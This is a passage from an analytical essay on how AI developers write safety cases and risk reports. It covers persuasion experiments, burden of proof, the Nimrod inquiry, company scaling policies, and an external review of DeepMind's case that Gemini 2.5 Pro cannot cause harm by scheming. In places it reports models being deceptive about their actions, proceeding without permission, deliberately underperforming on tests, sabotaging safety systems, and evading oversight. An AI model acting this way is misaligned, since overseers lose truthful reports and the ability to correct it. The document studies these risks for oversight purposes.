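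Conflicting or changing information is riskier for the author. Kerr and colleagues mention experiments in which it reduced the credibility of the message or its source. Anthropic's later change to its February risk rating and an outside reviewer's disagreement with a developer's conclusion are both information of this kind. Readers may therefore react worse to either than experiments on simple numerical ranges suggest.

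### Disclosing bad news first

Lawyers sometimes "steal thunder" by revealing a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested this tactic in mock trials, published in 1993. Jurors were kinder to a party when its own lawyer disclosed the damaging fact than when the opposing lawyer did. In a later study by Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams, the benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the tactic had been used on them.

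These trials compare hearing bad news from one side with hearing it from the other. A developer often has a third possibility, which is that nobody ever hears it. Suppose readers would rate the developer's honesty at 7 out of 10 if they never learned of a problem, at 6 if the developer disclosed it, and at 3 if an outsider did. If the chance that an outsider finds the problem is *p*, silence gives an average rating of:

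7 × (1 − *p*) + 3 × *p* = 7 − 4*p*

Disclosure gives 6, so it is the better choice whenever *p* is above one in four. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why a developer gains more from disclosure when it expects outside reviewers to read its internal evidence. It also shows why a developer has little tactical reason to disclose problems that only its own staff could find, even though readers most need the developer to tell them about those problems.

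Anthropic did something similar when it published Claude Mythos 5's criticisms along with its August report. Critics could still fault the passage the model called too reassuring, but they could no longer claim to have uncovered it. Readers cannot easily tell whether a company does this out of honesty or as a tactic. Judging by the later mock trials, a critic who persuaded readers that it was a tactic could undo much of the benefit.

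### Risk notices for health chatbots

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied how warnings affect people who use chatbots for health information. The experiment, which preregistered its hypotheses and recruited 500 US adults, found a clear fall in trust, but in a different kind of trust.

Zhou and colleagues had 384 people first read a series of cards, each of which named a chatbot risk, explained it briefly and illustrated it with a health conversation that had gone wrong. They varied whether the cards described general risks or risks specific to health, and whether people also got cards on why the risks arise, for example because a model generates text from probabilities and its sources are hard to trace. A comparison group of 116 people saw only the standard line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. Everyone then looked at the same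 five conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness, and answered questions about trust.

On a scale from 1 to 5, trust in chatbots for health information averaged 3.13 in the comparison group and 2.73 among people who had read the cards. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining why the risks arise may have lowered it a little more, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

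The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be chance. People who knew more about AI felt more confident with the cards, while people who dislike effortful thinking felt less confident with them. The cards shifted preferences from chatbots toward ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with living with a condition, but people still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship.

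This result doesn't show that stating objections lowers trust in a developer. The cards were direct warnings about a product rather than counterarguments, because these participants had read no document arguing that chatbots were safe. Zhou and colleagues also asked how much people trusted the product, whereas a developer deciding whether to state an objection wants to know how much readers will trust the developer.

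In a risk report, the closest equivalent to trust in a chatbot is the reader's estimate of the danger. The cards made people more worried about chatbots. Similarly, someone who reads about scaffolding may well become more worried about the model and still think better of the company that told her. Zhou and colleagues hoped the cards would lower trust, because many people overestimate how accurate chatbots are. They did not test whether people's trust ended up matching how reliable the chatbots were.

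Their comparison is also limited because the comparison group skipped the card stage altogether, so the groups differed in more than what they had read. The other participants had also spent time thinking about risk, rated how important each card was and written down their reflections. Few readers of a risk report do that much work on its limitations section.

### One-sided alarm

A document that warns of danger can also be one-sided. Suppose a critic adds scaffolding to the power-company model, gets it to complete two of the practice tasks and publishes a warning about blackouts. The developer had chosen tasks that were easier than a real attack, so the result does not show that the model could carry one out. If the warning doesn't mention this, it omits a strong objection, just as a safety case does if it never mentions scaffolding.

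The persuasive texts in Kerr and colleagues' experiments argued only for vaccines and nuclear power, so the experiments cannot show how readers would react to a warning. Kerr and colleagues suggest that future studies add texts arguing the opposite. Until such studies are done, we can only guess that readers who think AI is safe would respond to a balanced warning as readers who doubted nuclear power responded to a balanced case for it. The guess seems reasonable, since both groups would already have in mind the objections that a one-sided text leaves out.

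More alarming messages are not reliably more persuasive either. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, strong threats were slightly more persuasive than weak ones on average, but the likely range for a new study ran from a large loss in persuasiveness to a large gain. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which fear-based messages generally worked, and worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. Neither result is about stating counterarguments, since a strong threat can be presented with or without them.

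Including counterarguments may not help an alarming document if they are weak. One commenter on a list of arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe complained that its counterarguments were consistently bad, as if the authors had not talked to good critics. A single comment proves little, but it describes a risk that the experiments mostly miss, which is that readers who know the subject may take a weak objection as a sign that the author is biased or badly informed.

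In a passage posted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributes the public's negative view of AI to a much older distrust of companies, governments and the tech industry. He rejects the claim that company leaders caused it by warning about AI's dangers, and he doubts that upbeat marketing would win people back. He is defending his own conduct and offers no data. But if he is right, a single report, whether reassuring, alarming or balanced, would do little to change how much most people trust an AI company.

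### From short messages to risk reports

The vaccine texts in Kerr and colleagues' first experiment were 289 and 542 words long, so readers could easily tell whether the one they read was balanced or one-sided. In the nuclear experiment, people rated the balanced version as more balanced. A risk report can run to more than a hundred pages, and an objection on page 90 cannot affect the trust of someone who stops at page 5 or reads only a news story. For most of the public, the effect of stating an objection may depend on whether the summary includes it.

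Stating counterarguments could affect expert readers more than the small averages in these experiments suggest, in either direction. O'Keefe describes a well-supported finding that the quality of a message's arguments matters more to people who examine it closely. People examine messages more closely when the subject affects them personally or when they know a lot about it, and a regulator deciding whether to allow a release has good reason to read closely. An answer to a counterargument that only sounds competent might satisfy someone filling in an online survey but annoy a specialist, and a good answer should help a developer more with the specialist.

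The participants also had little to lose by being wrong. Their opinions about a nuclear plant would not determine whether one was built. The vaccine was a partial exception, since people were deciding about their own bodies. Someone who has to sign off on a release may worry more about an unanswered objection, because if it is correct, the document will be proof that she knew about it.

Commercial interest may be the biggest difference. Kerr and colleagues' texts had no named source, while readers of an AI company's risk report know who wrote it and roughly what the company would like it to conclude. Research on sponsored content, covering 61 papers, found that telling people a message was paid for lowered its credibility and made them more resistant to it. Readers of a risk report might likewise suspect that a company mentions an objection only to look honest.

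On the other hand, an admission is more believable when it hurts whoever makes it, and a company with billions of dollars at stake has more to lose by admitting a weakness than a health service does. Its admissions may therefore deserve more trust. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how damaging the admission is, since readers have little reason to be impressed by an objection that does the company no harm.

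### Trust that an author has not earned

Kerr and colleagues point out that people can misjudge who is trustworthy. They hope that openness about risks and uncertainty will be an honest signal that helps readers decide whom to believe. But they raised people's ratings of the nuclear text by rewriting it, without strengthening the case for the power plant. A developer could do the same for a safety case without making its model safer or its tests better.

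Suppose the power-company developer adds a limitations section and admits there that two of the practice tasks had confusing instructions, that the human demonstrations came from only a dozen people, and that the testers would have liked another week. These admissions are true but don't affect the conclusion much, and the section does not mention scaffolding. Many readers would not notice the gap, for the reasons in the previous section, and the admissions might make them less inclined to look for one. They could easily trust this developer more than one that published only the three-step argument, although both left out the same objection.

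## Choosing the form: arguing for safety or reporting both sides

A developer can fill a document with harmless admissions and omit the objection that matters, whatever it calls the document. Even so, the form affects what the developer looks for and what follows if it doesn't find it. In a safety case, a gap in the argument counts against the developer, whereas a developer can write a good risk report and still conclude that the risk is high. People who want developers to be honest about danger disagree about whether to ask for a safety case or a risk report.

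### Who has to prove what

The best argument for safety cases is that they put the burden of proof on the developer. Buhl and colleagues start from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. If a developer cannot, that counts as a finding, and critics can object to a release without first showing that the model is dangerous.

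The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose three developers have each built a model like the one in the power-company example. Developer A gives its model the best scaffolding it can build, and the model still fails the practice tasks. Developer B does the same, and its model passes. Developer C never tries scaffolding.

| Developer | If developers must show safety | If critics must show danger |
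|---|---|---|
| A: tested, model failed the tasks | Release | Release |
| B: tested, model passed the tasks | No release | No release |
| C: never tested | No release | Release |

The two rules give different results only for C. If critics have to show danger, C has no reason to run the test, because a good result would gain it nothing and a bad one would stop the release. If developers have to show safety, C must run the test before it can release anything.

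A duty to prove safety helps only with gaps that somebody notices. It might not have led anyone at Anthropic to check the contractor platforms where the company's biological-weapons filters were missing.

### Why arguing for safety may mislead the authors

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues against relying on safety cases. He wants companies to publish risk reports that contain nearly all the important non-public information about current and near-future risk. A report would cover whether the company kept its commitments, what had gone wrong, what employees said about the risks when interviewed, and where the evidence was too thin to rule a danger out. It would not have to estimate the overall risk.

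Greenblatt worries most about the effect on researchers inside the company, because someone who sets out to argue that a model is safe may start to think like an advocate. He also expects that a company would very likely carry on even if it could not make a good safety case, and that the people writing the case would feel pressure to make the company look good. Asking them for the strongest arguments on both sides would at least give them a better question to answer, although he concedes that they might still play down their concerns.

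Some of his other reasons are unrelated to bias. He doubts that companies will write sound safety cases for the risks he fears most, so readers will need the underlying evidence anyway. Experts also disagree widely about these risks, so evidence that each of them can interpret is more useful than one company's conclusion.

Greenblatt himself considers the burden-of-proof objection. Evidence will probably be sparse, and companies can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it. On the same evidence, the public might be told either that a company cannot argue for safety, which sounds like a reason to pause, or that there is no compelling evidence of risk, which sounds like permission to go ahead.

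He agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof, but he predicts that if people insisted on safety cases, developers would mostly write bad ones. Critics would point this out, but their criticism would not be compelling enough to make anyone take strong action. Employees would also become less likely to look for evidence of danger. He would rather have developers acknowledge when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety, and have outsiders object if they don't.

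Outsiders also know little about a company's secret internal models or how it trained them, so they cannot confidently rule out that a model is deliberately doing badly on tests. Greenblatt thinks it is unclear whether any AI company could now demonstrate safety to outsiders without giving them much more information. If none can, a company's failure to do so does not help readers tell whether it is careful or careless.

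One case at OpenAI gives some evidence for Greenblatt's view of what moves people to act. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the newsletter writer Zvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of why the company dropped a planned release in September 2026. Compared with its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI's safety concerns thus came from evidence of bad behaviour, not from a failure to argue that the model was safe. However, its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as an ordinary choice not to ship a model that would not have been good for users.

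One commenter on the Redwood Research post doubts that the framing makes much difference and thinks that calling the document a risk report would not give its authors enough incentive to write more about extreme dangers than they already do.

No published experiment appears to have given comparable teams the same evidence and asked some for a safety case and others for a risk report. In Enke's experiment, people neglected the hidden numbers less when given one extra line of instructions to consider them, so a small change to a task can change what people notice. But Enke's participants earned more by being accurate, whereas a developer's staff may benefit from being reassuring. Asking for both sides probably helps authors who have overlooked an objection more than it influences those who would prefer not to mention it.

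### The Nimrod safety case and Leveson's critique

Engineers had a similar dispute long before AI companies took up safety cases. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had worked with the UK Ministry of Defence on a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. The safety case should have revealed the danger of fuel leaking onto a hot pipe.

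The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people working on the safety case generally assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already believed. When BAE Systems handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards on its list were still marked as open.

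Nancy Leveson, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), attributes the general problem to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and to interpret evidence in its favour. If people's job is to show that a system is safe, they will concentrate on evidence that it is. She would instead have them try to show that it is unsafe.

In the power-company example, an engineer who followed her advice would start from the blackout, work backwards to everything that could let the model cause it, and probably think of scaffolding early on. An author who starts from the claim that the model cannot carry out the attack and collects support for it might never consider scaffolding.

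There was little direct evidence on how well safety cases work, so Leveson drew on general research about bias and on accidents such as the Nimrod crash. Accidents are an unrepresentative sample, because a safety case that finds a fault in time does not lead to an inquiry. The Nimrod crash shows that a safety case can fail in the way she describes, but not how often this happens or whether another kind of document would have worked better.

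Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They cite this against Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that people who evaluate AI systems should review a risk case alongside the safety case. But Feakins and colleagues also note that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. The Ministry's decision is therefore weak evidence against using both.

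### What AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety-critical systems at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the name and basic idea of a safety case without much of the method behind it. AI papers often justify safety cases by citing their use in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, but that justification fails if AI researchers don't also adopt the techniques used in those fields.

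AI safety cases mostly concern whether a finished model is safe to release, which leaves out most of the system's life. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues compare AI systems with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development. Tests, such as checking what a bird strike does to a propeller, are only one part of the argument. If an AI developer reports only its final tests, readers learn nothing about its earlier choices, including whether it could have removed dangerous material from the training data.

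They also criticise how some AI researchers structure their arguments. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without an argument explaining why the evidence supports it. The scaffolding objection in the power-company example applies to this kind of explanation. If the developer never writes the explanation down, critics will find it harder to see where the argument is weak.

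Older industries have tools for keeping track of objections between one document and the next. A hazard log lists each hazard and the measures taken against it. A named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In the UK, the usual test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the owner to stop when the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

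A log for the power-company model might include the objection that better scaffolding could change the test results, with a date for the next test and the name of the person who accepts the risk until then. The objection would stay visible after the author had finished the safety case. The Nimrod case shows that a log isn't enough by itself, since BAE Systems also had a list of hazards, and many were still open at the end.

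Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's criticism resembles their own. In their tradition, the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence of risk throughout development. They use the term "paper safety" for when this is done badly and the document merely rubber-stamps a decision. On this view, the remedy for biased AI safety cases is to do them properly.

That answers complaints about method well, but complaints about motive less well. The Nimrod safety case belonged to the older tradition, and its authors still wrote it to confirm what they believed. An AI company that adopted hazard logs and through-life safety cases would have better tools for finding objections, but its staff would still know which conclusion their employer wanted.

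### A safety case inside a risk report

Developers don't have to choose only one form. Greenblatt suggests that they could write a safety case, include it in the risk report and have it criticised there, as long as it isn't the main focus. For the power-company model, such a report could have four parts:

1. all the relevant evidence, including any tests with scaffolding and any tests the developer did not run;
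2. the three-step argument that the model cannot carry out the attack;
3. the best objections to that argument;
4. the developer's answers, and a plain statement of whether the argument still holds.

The last part keeps the main advantage of a safety case, because a developer that cannot defend its argument has to admit it. The first part provides the evidence Greenblatt wants, which readers can use even if they reject the argument. A board deciding on a release can focus on the answers, while a safety researcher can use the tests to build a different argument.

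The third part of the mixed form is its weak point, because people who have just spent months on a safety case may write feeble objections to it, even if they mean well. ("How to find the strongest objections" covers methods for finding better ones, including an approach called Assurance 2.0.) The mixed form is also longer than either of the others, and someone summarizing it could easily quote the safety case and leave out the criticism.

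Redwood Research's post proposes using outsiders to address the first of these problems. Greenblatt wants experts without conflicts of interest to review the report, add their own notes, request missing information and comment publicly on whether redactions remove key evidence of risk. The company could respond before publication. Ideally, outsiders working inside the company would write the whole report.

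He doesn't think outsiders would obviously do much better than employees at a company with a relatively strong safety team. But the public can more easily criticise a company for refusing access to a known group than for choosing an internal team whose members nobody outside can name. Embedding an outsider could also leave the company knowing less about the danger, because staff may share less evidence with one another if they expect the outsider to publish anything that makes the company look bad.

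All this would be fairly expensive and complicated. Greenblatt is sympathetic to not requiring the full version until AI can substantially speed up AI research, for example by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. But he wants companies to start practising now, even if they at first keep the right to stop the outsiders' report from being shared outside the company. Early trials could also show whether authors who have to include objections find any that they would otherwise have missed.

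### What the rules require

Some laws, standards and company policies constrain how authors handle evidence against their conclusions. The UK's Defence Standard 00-56 covers the safety of military systems, and AI researchers took their definition of a safety case from its 2007 edition. Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers, took effect in January 2026.

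The same comparison should include the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the September 2026 guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Text | Counterarguments | Limits of validity | Outside opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Standard 00-56 | Yes: authors should search for counter-evidence | Yes: a stated use and environment | Depends on the project |
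| EU Code of Practice | No separate duty, but random samples from tests | Yes: conditions under which the justification would fail | Yes: evaluators' reports, or a reason for having none |
| California's SB 53 | No: statements must not be false or misleading | No | No: only how far outsiders took part |
| Anthropic | Yes: "the case for risk" | Partly: a cut-off date, and later changes to safeguards | Only in some circumstances |
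| OpenAI | None reported | Covers one stage of training | None reported |
| Google DeepMind | No separate duty | Partly: reviews after release | Optional |

#### The UK standard and the two AI laws

The UK standard goes furthest. Its guidance tells authors to keep trying to refute the safety case throughout the system's life. They should search for counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could undermine a previously accepted argument, and record in the safety case what they found and what they did about it. This makes Leveson's opposite assignment part of the work on a safety case.

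A company that follows the EU code has to give the regulator, the AI Office, a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For the power-company model, one such condition would be much better scaffolding arriving within six months. The developer would have to write this objection down, even though the code does not call it a counterargument.

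The code also requires at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Because the samples are random, a company cannot pick only the flattering ones. But five samples are too few to show reliably how often a model passes, and readers cannot use them to detect a test the company left out. Most of this material goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most.

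California's law relies mainly on a rule against materially false or misleading statements by developers about catastrophic risk from their models. A developer that published all its passes and few of its failures, as in Gao's model, might break this rule even though every published result was real. But the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that never thought of a weakness could probably rely on this exemption, so the law gives developers little reason to look for weaknesses.

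OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the California law and the AI Act. Its risk processes apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally. They cover internal deployment only in some cases, and only for risks from models getting around oversight. A document can therefore follow such rules closely and still leave out much of what happens inside the company.

#### Anthropic's move away from proving safety

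Anthropic's policy once relied more on proof of safety. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the original version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Later versions required an "affirmative case" once a model could automate enough AI research. In it, the company would have had to identify the most immediate risks from models with goals of their own and explain how it had reduced them.

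According to its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy around regular risk reports.

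The current policy still refers to a "strong argument" for safety, but mainly as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic promises that if it is clearly ahead of every competitor in building highly capable models, it will delay its work until it has such an argument. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if all of them can make strong arguments. In other situations, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can go ahead without a strong argument if they judge that the benefits justify the risk. They need the board's explicit approval if their decision depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway.

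Anthropic's reason for the change is that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful developers might set the pace. Defenders of safety cases would reply that the change lets a developer report that it lacks a strong argument for safety and then carry on, which is the outcome they feared. Which side is right depends on how competitors would respond to a pause, and a better risk report cannot settle that.

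Anthropic's policy is more demanding about adverse evidence than either AI law. The company commits to putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to sharing what it finds. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are equally dangerous. It must also report noteworthy cases where its safeguards differed from those described in the previous report.

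Anthropic also asks its staff to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. Their comments may improve the report, but the policy does not require Anthropic to publish any. The best internal objection may therefore reach only the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

The policy requires a full external review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. However, the Trust can ask for a public or private review of any report.

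When a full review takes place, the reviewers must say whether they disagree with any key claim and why, and whether the redactions hide anything relevant to that disagreement. They need expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities and cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the company treated them. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment. "How to publish reviewers' disagreements" covers how it has gone so far.

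#### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the missing judge

OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI describes as an "evidence-based" argument "about risk". That description would also cover a document that finds the risk too high, so it doesn't clearly separate a safety case from a risk report. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

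According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines call for several senior managers to review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The authors would have to convince every reviewer, which gives the burden of proof some force, but the reviewers all work for OpenAI. The managers in charge of training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which could make them more careful or more eager for the case to look good.

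The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the later use of the model. Neither press account mentions a duty to include counterarguments or to ask outsiders for their views. The guidelines do recommend storing records of what AI agents did in a form that nobody can alter, which would help anyone who later wanted to check a safety case against what had happened.

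Zvi thought the guidelines would put companies "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out, but was not sure this would be enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases, and describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees and again before public release. This is closer to the through-life approach that Feakins and colleagues want, although the main reviewers are still inside OpenAI or on its foundation's board.

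Google DeepMind also judges its safety cases internally. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the company releases it only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes DeepMind naming three internal councils that might approve its response when a model triggers an early warning. The company may consult outsiders but does not have to, and its framework does not separately require it to present the arguments against the safety case.

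OpenAI's leaders have since proposed placing a burden of proof on the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a plan by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, under which companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability level. The plan would define these levels partly by how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own scores on this measure, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

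The plan doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. Anthropic's policy is clearer, recommending that third parties decide which developers have to argue for safety and whether their arguments are adequate. In the EU, the AI Office can already question a company's justification. Elsewhere, developers that have to show their models are safe mostly decide for themselves whether they have succeeded.

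## How to find the strongest objections

A rule that authors must look for counter-evidence doesn't tell them how to find it. The order of the search matters, because people who start from the author's own list of objections may never get far beyond it. A reviewer, or a developer checking its own document, can work like this:

1. Fix exactly what the document claims, about which system and use, and for how long.
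2. List the ways harm could happen before reading the author's list.
3. Go through each claim, inference and piece of evidence, looking for defeaters.
4. Build counter-cases against the load-bearing claims.
5. Rank everything by how far it would move the conclusion.

These steps draw on Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for writing and checking safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes how six outside reviewers applied it to a safety case for Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

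### Assurance 2.0 and the kinds of defeater

Users of Assurance 2.0 check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, try to defeat it, and then assess the risk from any doubts that remain. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. The author sets the case out as claims, arguments and evidence, and for each step has to write down why the lower claims are enough to establish the higher one. This gives critics something specific to attack.

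*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeaters by what they target. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust a piece of evidence. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in an inference, so the conclusion could be false even if all the premises are true.

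In the power-company example, an outside team could get the model to carry out the attack on a replica of the control system, which would rebut the claim that it cannot. A fault in the software that scored the practice tasks would undermine the evidence. The scaffolding objection undercuts the inference from the failed tasks to the conclusion.

The reader in that example lowered her estimate from 10% to 2% after reading the safety case. If an objection completely undercut the argument, she would go back to 10%, because the tests would no longer be evidence either way. A successful rebuttal would take her close to 100%. So a developer can't answer an undercutting defeater by pointing out that nobody has shown the model to be dangerous. Nor can a critic who has only undercut the argument claim that the model is dangerous.

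Shahandashti and colleagues use a notation in which objections to claims and inferences start with "unless" and objections to evidence start with "but". An easy way to start looking for objections is to finish sentences like "The model failed the practice tasks, so it cannot carry out the attack, unless..."

### Fixing the claim

In 2025, DeepMind researchers argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). They argued that a misaligned model could do so only if it matched the best humans at stealth and had basic situational awareness, which is the ability to use information about what it is and how people are using it. They used test results to argue that the model did not have both.

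The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Before they started, they asked DeepMind what it meant by its headline claim, and near the end they let it comment on a draft. Otherwise they had little contact with the company, unlike METR in its reviews of Anthropic ("How to publish reviewers' disagreements").

Each team member first read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody would just adopt the group's view. Together, these notes contained many of the problems the team later worked out in detail. People with more experience in AI and safety engineering spotted more problems. At the end, the team reread the notes and found points it had never followed up, such as the assumption that a model either can scheme or cannot, with nothing in between.

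The reviewers had trouble working out exactly what DeepMind was claiming. In DeepMind's diagram, the model "could not" cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. In the text, DeepMind made a narrower argument about harm through scheming, and in the abstract it called the model "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. DeepMind didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

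The reviewers also questioned how long the case would remain valid. DeepMind expected it to hold for the near future, including for the model's immediate successors within four months. But during those months its engineers would be trying to improve planning and awareness of context, which users want but which could also help a model scheme. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say what observations would make it stop relying on the case.

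The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or published it as research. They judged it by the much stricter standard for a release decision, so some of their criticisms are harsh if DeepMind meant it only as research. The reviewers themselves attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

When a claim is loosely worded, a critic can easily refute the broadest reading without addressing the intended one. A fairer critic challenges the narrowest claim the author plausibly meant and reports the loose wording as a separate problem.

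### Listing the ways harm could happen

DeepMind had considered three threats: sabotage of code, of research and of people's decisions. The reviewers brainstormed their own list and developed four routes to severe harm:

- a misaligned model deliberately weakens the company's safety systems, which a later model then exploits;
- staff rely on AI so much that they no longer understand the systems they are supposed to oversee;
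- a misaligned model causes harm directly;
- an employee gives a model too much access by mistake, and it causes harm that nobody intended.

DeepMind's tests for stealth and situational awareness provide little evidence about harm from over-reliance or mistaken access, which requires neither. This is a serious objection to the claim that the model could not cause severe harm, but a weak one to the claim that it could not do so by scheming.

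The reviewers recommend making such a list before looking at the developer's, but they had already read DeepMind's paper when they brainstormed their own. A larger team could assign this step to two or three people who know the technology and haven't yet seen the safety case.

Documents from another field can also suggest routes to harm that AI specialists overlook. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a safety case for an invented company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots. When Barrett and colleagues compared the case with official UK guidance on insider threats, they noticed that they had not considered AI influencing employees for the worse, or helping a malicious person get into systems and data.

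### Checking each step

Two members of the DeepMind review team divided the argument between them, examined every element and then criticised each other's work. They listed 20 defeaters and noted that DeepMind had already identified 10 of them.

| Part of the argument | Already on DeepMind's list | Added by the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Headline claim | Nothing | Broader than the argument for it |
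| Severe harm takes both stealth and situational awareness | Nothing | One may be enough; the model's surroundings can supply what it lacks; the cited experts don't agree on the level needed |
| Oversight that works on people will work on AI | AI may be faster, have more chances to do harm or have superhuman skills; companies may oversee it less closely or save money on oversight | No evidence of how well the oversight works |
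| The tests show that the model lacks the abilities | Tests too hard or too specific; results that understate ability; few human results to compare with | Model mostly tested without its usual tools; too little variety in the situational-awareness tests; arbitrary pass mark |

DeepMind's researchers were good at doubting their tests and their comparison with human employees, but they listed no objections to the scope of the headline claim or to the idea that severe harm requires both abilities. An author who has settled on an argument might stop looking for objections to those parts of it. The pattern isn't exact, since the reviewers elsewhere quote DeepMind as calling its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

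DeepMind called its own defeaters important but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. It neither estimated the risk they left nor explained why that risk was acceptable. A reader could therefore see ten honest admissions without learning how much any of them mattered. ("How to write an objection and its answer" covers what such an answer needs.)

#### Looking for counterexamples

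DeepMind's argument that a model would need exceptional stealth relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found cases where people had caused such harm without hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

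CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that it was talking about deliberate sabotage. That reply only partly answers the objection, because controls that miss a disastrous mistake would probably also miss the same change made on purpose. But neither case shows how easily a model could find such a change.

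The reviewers also opened the sources that DeepMind cited. The diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as support for the premise about oversight, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph drawing an analogy with human employees. DeepMind cited one paper to show that harm requires situational awareness, but that paper also describes failures that do not require it. Any reader can make checks like these in a few hours, without access to the model.

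#### Weighing the evidence

For each claim, the reviewers asked how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the evidence is about equally likely either way, it hardly supports the claim, no matter how many tests produced it.

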